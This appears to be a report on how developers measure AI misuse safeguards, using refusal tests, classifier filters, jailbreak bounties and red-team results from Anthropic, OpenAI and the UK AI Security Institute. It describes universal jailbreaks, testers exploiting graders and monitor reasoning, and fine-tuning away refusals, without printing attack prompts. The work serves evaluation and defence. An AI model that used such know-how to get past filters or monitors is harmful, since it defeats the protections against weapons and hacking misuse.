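OpenAI connects the two levels in its 2025 *Preparedness Framework*. After matching safeguards to each route to severe harm, staff choose how to measure each safeguard's efficacy and what threshold it should reach. The framework's examples for malicious users are mostly claims about outcomes, such as that users can't get the dangerous ability out of the model, or that monitoring stops or catches them before they do an unacceptable amount of harm.

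Real requirements tend to be looser. In May 2025 Anthropic's policy required its ASL-3 safeguards to make the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a model's abilities in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) interprets this as identifying the most likely ways a model could help individuals with a basic scientific or technical background obtain and use such weapons, and putting "significant obstacles" in their way. Anthropic assumed that these people would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and it counted only the harm that advanced AI adds to what attackers could do with the tools of 2023.

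Anthropic acknowledged that others could read the policy more strictly, as requiring it to block every path or stop every attempt. It chose a qualitative reading because it had no solid real-world statistics to base a number on. The weakness of this reading is that "significant" doesn't specify how long a filter must delay an attacker, which could be an afternoon or a year.

Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic made a much more testable prediction. It expected highly effective universal jailbreaks to be publicly known on no more than about 10–20% of days. If they were available half the time, anyone could see that the safeguards had fallen short.

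### Sorting the safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute distinguishes three types of safeguard for the plan in step 2. System safeguards, such as refusal training and filters, keep people who can use the model from getting harmful help. Access safeguards, such as identity checks, keep threat actors from using the model. Maintenance safeguards keep the other two types effective over time, for instance by finding and fixing new jailbreaks.

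The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, sorts them into five groups according to how they work:

- Capability limitation keeps dangerous knowledge out of the model, for example by filtering its training data.
- Behavioural alignment trains the model to refuse harmful requests.
- Detection and intervention covers filters and monitoring, together with the response to an alarm, from blocking an answer to calling the police.
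- Access control determines who can use the model, which abilities they can reach and what the model itself can connect to.
- Supporting ecosystem measures help others defend themselves. A developer might support better screening of DNA orders, for example.

The first three groups are mostly system safeguards. The Forum has no group for maintenance and treats bug bounties as a way of testing safeguards. The institute's scheme has no obvious place for DNA screening, because its paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, is about technical measures that stop users from getting harmful help from a model. A developer that uses only the Forum's headings could easily leave out filter maintenance, so it makes sense to check a list against both schemes.

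### Mapping each safeguard to a step and a user

Besides naming each safeguard, the developer needs to write down which step towards harm it should interrupt and where it runs, because a list of names doesn't show whether anything is missing. To misuse a hosted model, a person has to open an account, get useful answers and keep getting them for as long as the project takes. The project itself also has steps. OpenAI tests its models on five stages of creating a biological threat, from ideation to release, and a filter that recognises questions about only one stage misses questions about the other four.

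Safeguards should cover every product, every group of users and the developer's own staff. OpenAI's 2025 framework includes significant AI agents that only its staff use, and the company reviews an existing model again when it changes how people can use it. Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to document how its models would meet the standard on other companies' platforms. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the company's filters as consistent across these platforms, with some technical differences in monitoring and in how it responds to new jailbreaks. Anthropic kept the detailed documentation confidential.

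The table below is a plan for Heron. Its developer offers a chat app, sells access to businesses that build products on the model, exempts some vetted laboratories from the filter, and lets staff use Heron internally.

| Safeguard | Type (institute; Forum) | Step it should interrupt | Chat app | Business customers | Vetted laboratories | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Access; access control | Opening an account | Email address only | Company, but not its users | Manual vetting | Staff login |
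| Refusal training | System; behavioural alignment | Getting a useful answer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Filter on requests and answers | System; detection and intervention | Getting a useful answer | Yes | Yes | No, exempt | No |
| Account bans | Access; detection and intervention | Continuing for weeks | Yes | Company, but not its users | Yes | No |
| Jailbreak bounty and fixes | Maintenance; no group | Reusing a known jailbreak | Yes | Yes | No | No |

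The safeguards in different rows affect one another. Heron's developer bans abusive users of the chat app, but it asks only for an email address, so a banned user can return within minutes. Clymer and colleagues pair bans with identity checks in their own example for this reason. The columns also show gaps. If someone steals a staff login, refusal training is the only safeguard left to prevent a dangerous answer. If a business customer's own customer misuses Heron, the developer can only ban the whole business, which it may be reluctant to do.

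### When the developer publishes the weights

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. If Heron's developer did this, most of the table would no longer apply. The developer can't make strangers run a filter on their own computers, ban them or recall their copies. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the developer permanently loses these options once the weights are public. Refusal training stays in the model, but people can often remove it easily by fine-tuning the model (training it further on new examples). The institute reported that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open models. The best of these trailed closed models by only four to seven months in cyber abilities, so very capable systems can be left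 with this shorter list of safeguards.

The requirement also has to change, because Heron's requirement was written for an attacker who had no copy of the model. When the weights are public, anyone can have a copy, so the developer has to assess what an attacker could do after retraining the model.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (August 2025) puts two techniques among the most important for open-weight models: curating the training data to leave out dangerous material, and auditing the model by giving testers full access to the weights and having them try to retrain it. The audit doesn't itself reduce the danger, but its result can lead a developer to withhold the weights. The developer can also release the model in stages and watch how people use it before publishing the weights. Filters supplied with an open model are trivial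 to switch off, but the institute still sees some value in them against accidents and unsophisticated users. These judgements are the best guesses of its technical staff.

The evidence for curating data is promising but mixed. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and the non-profit research group EleutherAI trained several language models from scratch on data filtered to remove text about biological threats. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such text, whereas earlier methods applied after training had struggled to withstand more than a few dozen. These models were small, at 6.9 billion parameters. In October 2026, the institute's *Updates on AISI's work* summarised a study of open models for proteins, in which data filtering was effective and selective but "not necessarily durable against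 fine-tuning". The Frontier Model Forum adds that users can get around this kind of safeguard by supplying the missing knowledge with their question.

Someone who steals the weights of a closed model is in the same position as someone who downloads an open one. The institute's principles don't cover security against theft, so a developer that uses them has to address it separately. In a later Risk Report, Anthropic lists the security of its weights alongside its filters, monitoring and other misuse safeguards.

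### Missing pathways, exempt users and double counting

A developer can test its safeguards thoroughly and still miss a route to harm that it never listed. Clymer and colleagues give an example safety case that rests explicitly on the claim that the model poses no risk of the relevant kind except by helping novices along one pathway. If that claim is wrong, good test results for the pathway are not enough to support the safety case's conclusion.

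Anthropic disclosed two gaps of this kind in its documents from May 2025. The requirement covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the new filters initially covered only biological ones. Anthropic also provisionally excluded from its main analysis attackers who need only a short exchange with the model, for example to draw up a plan that they then carry out alone. It considered such attacks less likely and expected its safeguards to help anyway, but admitted that it couldn't be confident. Outsiders can't easily look for further gaps, because the company keeps the details of its threat scenarios secret to avoid suggesting ideas to attackers.

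Exemptions are often reasonable, since a vaccine laboratory may need answers that a filter would block, but a small exempt group can account for much of the remaining risk. Suppose people make 1,000 serious attempts to misuse a model, and its filter stops 99% of those it checks (both figures are invented). If the filter checks them all, 10 succeed. If 20 of the attempts come from exempt accounts and nothing else stops them, about 30 succeed. Anthropic's 2025 policy therefore required other controls that give equivalent assurance for exempt users. The company vets these users by hand, monitors their use and watches for leaks of their access keys to the model.

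Counting the same safeguard more than once makes protection look stronger than it is. Anthropic's summary of its 2025 measures lists the bug bounty under defence in depth, red-teaming and monitoring. This is legitimate because one programme can serve several purposes, but a reader who counted the entries would overestimate the number of separate safeguards.

Double counting can also distort a measurement. Suppose a red team needs 40 hours to find a jailbreak when nobody bans its accounts, and bans would add 20 hours. The correct total is 60. If the developer bans the testers during the exercise, measures 60 hours and then adds 20 for bans, it gets 80. Clymer and colleagues avoid this by leaving the red team's accounts open in the main test. The developer tells testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their score, which it estimates from a separate test of how hard it is to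 get a new account.

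## Measuring refusals and filters on fixed test sets

A fixed test set is a list of harmful and harmless requests that a developer sends to a model to see which ones it helps with. It is usually the cheapest way to get evidence about a safeguard. Because the list stays the same, the developer can quickly compare two filters, or this month's model with last month's. The result shows how the safeguards treat requests like those on the list, but it is much weaker evidence of whether they would stop someone who keeps rewriting a request to get past them.

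### Writing the requests

Heron's requirement calls for 100 representative questions about making a biological weapon. The developer can't collect these from ordinary use, because if one conversation in 100,000 is seriously harmful, a random sample of 5,000 will probably contain none. Specialists therefore have to write the questions, covering each step of the pathway in the requirement, and then vary the language, wording and pretext. Some variants should use disguises that weren't in the filter's training data. Otherwise a high score may only mean that the filter recognises examples it was trained on.

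The choice of questions can greatly change the result. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited outsiders to get an Anthropic model to answer ten forbidden questions. The outsiders submitted more than 30 successful reports for the easiest question but only four for the hardest. A developer that tested only questions like the hardest one would overrate its safeguards.

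Public question sets can understate how well filters block dangerous requests. In May 2025 Anthropic ran its new filters on two of these sets, and they blocked 64.6% of the WMDP benchmark and 72.3% of the Virology Capabilities Test. A question counted as blocked if the filters stopped either the question or the model's answer. The filters blocked 100% of requests from Anthropic's own attack-planning trial. Anthropic had not expected to block everything in the public sets, because their creators had deliberately left out the most hazardous material.

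The harmless requests should include a random sample of real conversations, to measure how often the filter wrongly flags a typical user's requests. They should also include questions closely related to the forbidden subjects, such as a nurse might ask about poisoning or a student about how vaccines work. Sharma and colleagues found that their filters' false alarms were more noticeable on chemistry questions than on general traffic. An average over all users hides this, since most never ask about chemistry.

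### Grading how much an answer helps

Refusals are easy to count, but a model can refuse a request and still help the user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes answers in which the model declined the explicit request and then gave related practical details. A grader that checked only for a refusal would have passed these answers. A model can also agree to help and then produce something useless.

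Sharma and colleagues graded the content instead. A helpful-only model, trained to be helpful but not to refuse, answered each forbidden question several times. A language model then made a rubric of the details that kept recurring, such as a temperature or a type of procedure. A grading model gave the answer under test a point for each detail in the rubric and compared the total with the helpful-only average. In the contest with outsiders, an answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half that average. If helpful-only answers averaged 8 points, an answer would need at least 4 to count as harmful.

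The choice of cut-off affects the success rate. In a later automated test, the same team counted answers as successful if they covered only a quarter of the topics, provided at least two of them were harmful. Two developers can therefore report the same success rate but have used different standards for success.

A rubric score also doesn't show whether the instructions would work. Long answers can earn points through sheer volume, and Sharma and colleagues concluded that their most successful testers had mostly exploited the grading rather than got past the filters. The grading model may also fail. Anthropic's web article *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that in the company's public contest in February 2025, the grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for one question. Rerunning the grader would have changed only 0.26% of the results, but a developer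 that counts ungraded answers as safe makes its safeguards look better than they are.

Graded answers can show whether a jailbreak makes the model less useful. In the February contest, successful answers scored below the helpful-only average on seven of the eight questions. On one question, they averaged 6.0 points, compared with the helpful-only average of 9.6. But the testers moved on as soon as they reached the passing score, so they had no reason to seek better answers. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) later found that a well-resourced attacker could get past Anthropic's deployed filters and keep almost all of the model's performance.

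### Testing the model with and without its safeguards

To find out what the safeguards contribute, the developer has to run the same requests on the pre-mitigation model, which has no safeguards, and on the post-mitigation model, which has them. Sharma and colleagues did this with a random tenth of the queries from their contest:

| Version of the model | Share of queries that got a harmful answer |
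|---|---|
| Helpful-only | About 16% |
| With refusal training | About 14% |
| With refusal training and a filter on requests | 2% |
| With refusal training and filters on requests and answers | 0.5% |

About 84% of the attacks failed even without safeguards, probably because the testers had changed the questions so much in trying to disguise them. The 99.5% failure rate in the last row therefore overstates the safeguards' effect. Of the queries that would have succeeded, the full set of safeguards stopped about 97% (1 − 0.5/16), and refusal training alone stopped about one in eight. These figures estimate e, the share of risk that the safeguards remove, but only for this collection of queries and only if each success is equally harmful.

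*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should publish a model's test results both with and without safeguards. Results with safeguards don't show how much harm would follow if someone got past them or stole the weights. Results without safeguards show the model's dangerous abilities, but not whether the developer can safely offer it from its own servers.

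Each result also affects how to interpret the other. A model that agrees to dangerous requests but lacks the ability to help may be safe to release, though a more capable successor with equally weak refusals could be dangerous. If a model has the ability but refuses reliably, the developer may be able to offer it as a hosted service but should not publish the weights.

The same researchers demonstrated the idea on models from 2024 in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both scored 70–75% on a set of chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. The researchers then rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests. GPT-4o complied with 50% of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. Judged by a knowledge test alone, the two models would have seemed about equally dangerous. The researchers had no access to the pre-mitigation models,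 so they used the mild questions as a substitute for a true pre-mitigation test.

Publishing test results both with and without safeguards is difficult for two practical reasons. First, developers often train a model to refuse at the same time as they train it to be useful, so a version without safeguards may not exist until someone builds it. Bowen and colleagues point out that Meta described some models as tested "without guardrails" although they still refused some requests. In a capability test, a refusal looks like an inability, and the developer underestimates the danger. Second, detailed results could help attackers, so the researchers would accept a public statement of whether the model crossed a set threshold, with the details going to government bodies.

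A review of developers' reports in early 2025 found that OpenAI had published both pre-mitigation and post-mitigation results for o1. Anthropic had published only pre-mitigation results for Claude 3 and 3.5, and Google only post-mitigation results for Gemini 1.5. Anthropic now offers the same underlying model in two forms, most recently as Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is available to vetted organisations that apply.

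For the previous pair, Anthropic tested hacking ability with the safeguards off. In 245 of 250 attempts, the model wrote a working attack on an old version of Firefox with some defences removed. Anthropic didn't publish separate hacking scores for Fable 5.1. The filters fired consistently across these tests. When they fire, most of Anthropic's products pass the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 gives no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8. That follows for the test requests as written, but people who disguise their requests may get a different result.

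### Recall, false positives and base rates

Two rates describe a filter's performance on a test set. Recall is the share of harmful requests it catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests it wrongly flags. Neither rate is very informative alone. For example, a filter that blocks every request has perfect recall but a false-positive rate of 100%.

Suppose a model receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter has 95% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.5% (all invented figures):

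| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Filter flags | 95 | About 50,000 |
| Filter lets through | 5 | About 9,950,000 |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 |

Only about one flagged request in 530 is harmful, even though both rates look good, because the base rate, the share of all requests that are harmful, is one in 100,000 here. If the developer banned an account after a single flag, nearly all the people it banned would be innocent. Reviewing every flag for two minutes would take its staff about 1,670 hours.

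Overall accuracy is misleading here because a filter that never flagged anything would be right 99.999% of the time, compared with about 99.5% for this filter.

Cutting the false-positive rate tenfold, to 0.05%, would leave about 5,000 false alarms, and about one flag in 54 would be correct. Raising recall from 95% to 99% would stop only four more requests, but if one of them came from someone capable of building a weapon, stopping it could matter more than all the false alarms. Recall counts every missed request equally, although the people who get past a filter may well be the most skilled.

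A filter typically gives each request a score, and the developer chooses the threshold at which the filter blocks a request. A lower threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. Sharma and colleagues first set limits on false positives, then chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless as a precaution. It calls these requests a "safety margin", and it made this margin larger for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models. The Frontier Model Forum suggests combining several detection methods, or adjusting a filter's sensitivity based on the context and the user's history, to get a better trade-off than a single threshold allows.

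### What zero failures can show

Suppose a developer tests a model on 300 harmful requests and it gives useful help with none of them. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, the upper limit at 95% confidence. For 300 tests the limit is about 1%, because a safeguard that failed 1% of the time would have about a 5% chance of passing them all. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 tests without a failure.

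The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and that the test requests are a random sample of the requests the safeguard will face. Attackers break the second assumption because they search for requests that work, which they can then reuse or share. A safeguard that fails on 1% of the test set may therefore fail nearly every time for someone who knows which wording to use.

Large test sets often break the first assumption. In May 2025 Anthropic applied known jailbreak techniques to 25 harmful biology questions, producing about 10,000 test prompts. Its filters blocked 99.7% of them, so about 30 got through. Suppose the set consisted of 400 techniques, each applied once to every question. The 30 failures could be scattered across many techniques, none of which worked reliably, or 25 of them could come from a single technique that worked on every question. That technique would be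 a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on nearly all harmful requests in a subject. The block rate would be 99.7% in either case, so developers should report the success rate of the best technique as well as the average.

### Constitutional Classifiers in 2025

Anthropic has published more figures on its Constitutional Classifiers than most developers have on any filter. The "constitution" is a written list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content, such as explaining school chemistry (allowed) and acquiring restricted chemicals (forbidden). A helpful-only model writes requests and answers for every category, and software then translates them, rephrases them and puts them in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic trained two classifiers on this material and on ordinary harmless text. One reads the user's request, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop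 it partway through.

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 people actively took part, and the researchers estimated that they spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval of about 3,200 to 7,400. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail a helpful-only model gave.

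One report had seemed to succeed, but only because a fault in the surrounding software let through up to 128 tokens (roughly 100 words) after the filter had flagged the answer. In risk management terms, this was a failure of operation, and testing the classifier alone would not have revealed it.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, so the company could not have put it into general use. The team then built a cheaper version that covered only chemical weapons and tested it automatically on about 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts. The jailbreak success rate fell from 86% with refusal training alone to 4.4% with the filters. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. The filters added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.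 With a constitution that again covered all four kinds of weapon, the same method had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%.

These results come from two different filters and shouldn't be combined. The prototype that withstood thousands of hours of attack refused 44% of traffic. The practical version had at that point faced only automated attacks.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a public contest to jailbreak a system that guarded against questions about chemical weapons. Over a week, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got the system to answer all eight of the contest's questions in the first five days. Four participants then did so, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total. Each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more. The contest was in some ways easier than a real attack, because participants learned at once from the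 grader whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic left the filters unchanged throughout.

Anthropic tested the biological weapons filters it deployed in May 2025 by rerunning successful attacks from its earlier bounty. The new filters blocked 98.3% of these attacks, and the prototype blocked 93.1%. This comparison favours the new filters, because the attackers had designed their attacks against an early version of the system and couldn't adapt them to its replacement.

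Anthropic also tested how well it could repair a filter by training the filter on variations of newly reported jailbreaks. The success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%, but false positives on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Both false-positive rates are far above the average for general traffic, and biologists are most likely to notice them.

### Later versions and figures from 2026

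*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., January 2026) describes a redesigned classifier that reads the request and the answer together, because additional testing had found weaknesses in filters that judged an answer without seeing the request. To save money, the team added a first stage that screens every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to this classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on the model's internal activity as it writes. The team compared four systems, each of which had to stop attackers from getting useful answers to eight questions. They called an attack a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got useful answers to more than five of them.

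| System | Computing cost (earlier filters = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier separate filters | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One filter for request and answer | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly uses much less compute than the earlier filters, although its compute is measured relative to those filters and not to the model itself. It refused slightly more real traffic than the two systems before it, but still only one request in 2,000.

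The evidence that the new system is harder to beat is weaker. At the earlier filters' rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities. If attempts were independent, the chance of finding one or none would be about 12% even if the new system were no better. Independence is also doubtful, because testers learn as they go.

Testers in the bounty spent about 1,700 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. They had also found none in the two-stage system without a probe, but Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the bounty found some in that system, with substantial effort and automated tools. A count of zero therefore depends on who does the testing, which is one reason to also test with more capable attackers.

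Refusal rates did not stay low in Anthropic's next generation of models. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic expected the safeguards to trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure is not directly comparable with 0.05% of requests, because a session can contain many requests and Fable's safeguards cover more subjects, including hacking. But Anthropic had also chosen to be much more cautious. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon.

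In August Anthropic rewrote that filter's constitution and retrained the filter, which cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked. Anthropic said it had verified that the new filter still generally caught harmful requests, but it gave no recall figure with the announcement, so outsiders can't tell whether the new filter misses more of them than the old one did.

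The September 2026 system card has figures for Fable 5.1's refusals. Anthropic tested the model in seven languages and 16 subject areas, without the additional filters it uses in practice:

| Measure | Through the developer interface, with no added instructions | On Claude.ai, with Anthropic's standing instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless responses to harmful requests | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0% | 0.34% |

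The standing instructions cut the share of harmful responses from 5.33% to 0.47%, a factor of about 11, but also caused a few unnecessary refusals. A business that builds on the bare model doesn't get this protection unless it writes similar instructions. Averages over 16 subjects are also weak evidence about the most severe risks. Fable 5.1 scored almost two percentage points below Claude Opus 5 through the developer interface, mainly because of its answers about illegal drugs.

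A model can look much safer on single requests than in whole conversations. On child safety, the bare model gave a harmless response to 99.90% of single harmful requests, but it behaved appropriately throughout only 84% of test conversations. On Claude.ai, the figure for conversations was 100%. The single-request and conversation tests used different scenarios and grading rules, so the gap between them isn't an exact measure of how much the model's behavior worsens as a conversation goes on, but it does suggest that a test set should include conversations.

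The card also reports that Fable 5.1's filters for hacking "fully saturate" Anthropic's test of recall, leaving no room for a higher score. The test can still detect when a filter gets worse, but not when it improves. The filters blocked much less defensive programming, such as fixing known flaws, than Fable 5's did, but more than Opus 5's did.

### Measuring what a model no longer knows

Refusal rates don't show whether a developer has succeeded in removing dangerous material from the training data, because a model without the knowledge may still try to answer and get it wrong. The developer needs a capability test, ideally on two models that differ only in whether their training data included the material. Both should be helpful-only versions, so that a refusal isn't mistaken for a lack of knowledge.

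Suppose an unfiltered model scores 70% on a test with four choices per question and a filtered one scores 34% (invented figures). Guessing gives 25%, so the score above chance falls from 45 points to 9, a reduction of 80%. The developer should also test neighbouring subjects to see what useful knowledge the filtering removed. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a model may still work out dangerous information by combining harmless facts. The test should therefore include whole tasks as well as factual questions. Testers should also repeat the test after giving the model relevant documents or further training, as *Deep Ignorance* did with further training.

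Removing material from a model's training data can have a clear effect and still leave the model far more dangerous than its predecessor. Suppose a new model would score 90% on a hacking test if the developer trained it on everything, but scores 80% because the developer removed material about cyberattacks (these figures are also invented). Removing that material doubles the share of the test that the model fails, from 10% to 20%.

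Suppose the developer's previous model scored 30%. The new model would have gained 60 points without the filtering and still gains 50 with it, so the filtering removes a sixth of the increase. A developer that reported only the drop from 90% to 80% would show that the safeguard works but leave out that the new model is far better at hacking than the one it replaced.

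## Testing the whole system against people who try to get past it

Red-teaming can show whether the safeguards hold up against someone who adapts after each failure, which a fixed test set can't. But a report that red-teamers found no jailbreak means little without details of who tried and for how long, because the same result could come from two employees working for an afternoon or ten specialists working for a month.

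### Designing the exercise

The novice in Heron's requirement has three months, or about 520 hours of full-time work. The developer could pay a few novices to attack Heron for that long, but their failure would be weak evidence about the thousands of other people who might try. It makes more sense to recruit people who are better at jailbreaking than the expected attacker, and to have biologists judge the answers they get. If these testers fail, a novice will probably fail too. This inference only holds if the testers are at least as strong as the attackers in the requirement.

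Skilled testers may get past safeguards that would stop a novice, which can make the safeguards look weaker than they are. That error at least leads to caution. It may also be smaller than it seems, since someone with no training in biology can still be skilled with language models or copy a jailbreak that an expert has published.

Testers rarely have as much time as a real attacker, so developers often compensate with better access. According to the Frontier Model Forum, many developers give testers at least the access they expect attackers to have, and sometimes more, such as higher limits on the number of requests or the model's weights. Penetration testers, who break into companies' networks by invitation, often start from inside part of the network for the same reason. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on a family of models released in July, describes testers who,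 unlike real attackers, could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations and immediately see how the filters had labelled each attempt. Developers have to judge how many months of ordinary access this extra access is worth. Granting it also adds some risk, so they may need to vet the testers more carefully.

Pay affects how hard people try. As a hypothetical example, suppose a bounty pays $15,000 for a universal jailbreak and a tester expects a 5% chance of finding one. The expected payment is $750, so someone who could earn $100 an hour elsewhere has reason to stop after seven or eight hours. The four people who got through every level of Anthropic's public contest in February 2025 are each estimated to have spent at least three times as long on it as the average participant. Hourly pay keeps testers working longer but gives them less reason to succeed than a bounty does,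 so a developer may want to offer both.

The developer should define success before the exercise starts, and the definition should match the requirement. In many exercises, testers look only for universal jailbreaks. Heron fails its requirement if a novice gets useful answers to more than 5 of the 100 questions, so an attack that works on 10 of them shows that the safeguards have failed, even though it isn't universal. The developer should also withhold some questions from the testers, to see whether an attack works on questions it wasn't designed for.

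For hacking, OpenAI instead required an attack on GPT-5.6 to first produce forbidden answers to several example requests. OpenAI then tried the attack on long series of hacking tasks, because it believes serious misuse in this area takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If an attacker needs a new jailbreak for every exchange, the work becomes slow and expensive.

Finally, the developer needs a rule for when to stop testing, because it is tempting to stop while the results look good. If testers find a jailbreak and engineers fix it, the count of hours should start again, because the fix has changed the system. The exercise should end with a test of the version that people will use. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated the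 safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

### Measuring what the testers achieved

The simplest measure is the share of harmful requests that the system fulfils. As with fixed test sets, a low share can hide an attack that works nearly every time. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports more than 300,000 chat interactions in the February 2025 contest, so the four winners' successes were bound to be a tiny share of the total.

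OpenAI also uses a measure that is closer to an attacker's point of view. It gives an automated attacker a limited number of attempts and counts the model as successful only if none of them gets unsafe help. However many attempts it allows, one unsafe response counts as a failure, so the score reflects the model's weakest response rather than its average one.

A second measure is the time testers need to find a universal jailbreak. Hours are easier to relate to a requirement than percentages are, since Heron's attacker has about 520 hours. But testers' hours are hard to compare, because an expert gets more done in an hour than a novice does, and a tester who can see the filter's reasoning gets more done than one who can't. The measure also leaves out the time needed to use a jailbreak, which may be minutes once somebody posts it online.

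The third measure is how good the model's help is once someone gets past the safeguards. OpenAI used automated methods to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, then tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks. With the blocking system off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced its performance. With blocking on, the jailbreak's success rate was 10.0%, and it fell to 0% after further repairs.

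These four numbers are more informative together than any one alone. The model's own refusals gave almost no protection against this attack, so most of the protection came from the blocking system. The final 0% is the weakest evidence of the four, because the engineers already knew the attack when they made the repairs.

### The UK AI Security Institute's results

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) contains the broadest published comparison of how long it takes to get past models' safeguards. It covers models released up to October 2025. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. With these jailbreaks, the systems gave forbidden information with an accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

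The time needed to get past safeguards varied greatly. In one leading system, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and use a publicly known weakness. In another, released six months later, an expert needed more than seven hours and had to develop a new attack. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the best-defended subjects. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the institute's staff, reported that getting past safeguards took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. He also reported that open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

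The institute's later results concern single models and are mostly about hacking:

| System | Subject | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Leading model, 2024–2025 | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Leading model released six months later | Biological misuse | More than 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | Hacking | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | Hacking | Often within hours, in every round of testing |

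The jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 worked on long tasks, such as finding flaws in software and writing attacks that exploit them, and they appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI fixed the ones the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

The rows in the table don't establish a trend, because they differ in subject and the testers of GPT-5.6 had the wording of OpenAI's policies and could see its monitor's reasoning. The first two rows are single tests of two systems that the institute did not name. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop an attack like the seven-hour one. It also cautions that a model's compliance rate may not indicate risk, because the rate doesn't show whether a novice could use the information.

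The results support two firmer conclusions. First, experts with good access have broken into leading systems in less than a working day, so these systems would fail a requirement that no one can ever get past their safeguards. Second, safeguards don't automatically improve as models become more capable. The institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks in a public competition, and found that the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). How much effort the developer had put into defences seemed to matter most. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some systems released at around the same time, and some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

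### When nobody gets in

A red team's failure to break in is still evidence, and we can estimate how much. Testers in one of Anthropic's bounties spent about 1,700 hours on the newest filters that Cunningham and colleagues describe and found no universal jailbreak. If we assume for simplicity that every hour of testing has the same small chance of finding one, the rule for zero failures in fixed test sets also applies to hours. At 95% confidence, the chance is then at most about 3/1,700 per hour, or one success in roughly 570 hours.

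This rules out a system that such testers could usually break within 100 hours, but it doesn't rule out success by one persistent attacker. At the upper limit, someone as skilled as the average tester who worked on it for 520 hours would have about a 60% chance of getting in. To bring that figure below 5%, the developer would need about 30,000 hours of testing without a success. The true chance may be far lower than the limit, and a novice is less skilled than most bounty hunters, but the developer can't establish either point from the testing hours alone.

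The assumption that all hours of testing are equal is also wrong. Most testers may have no chance of success and a few may have a very good one, like the experts who broke an earlier version of these filters after the bounty hunters had failed. The developer may learn less from another thousand hours of testing by the same group than from a hundred hours by a different one.

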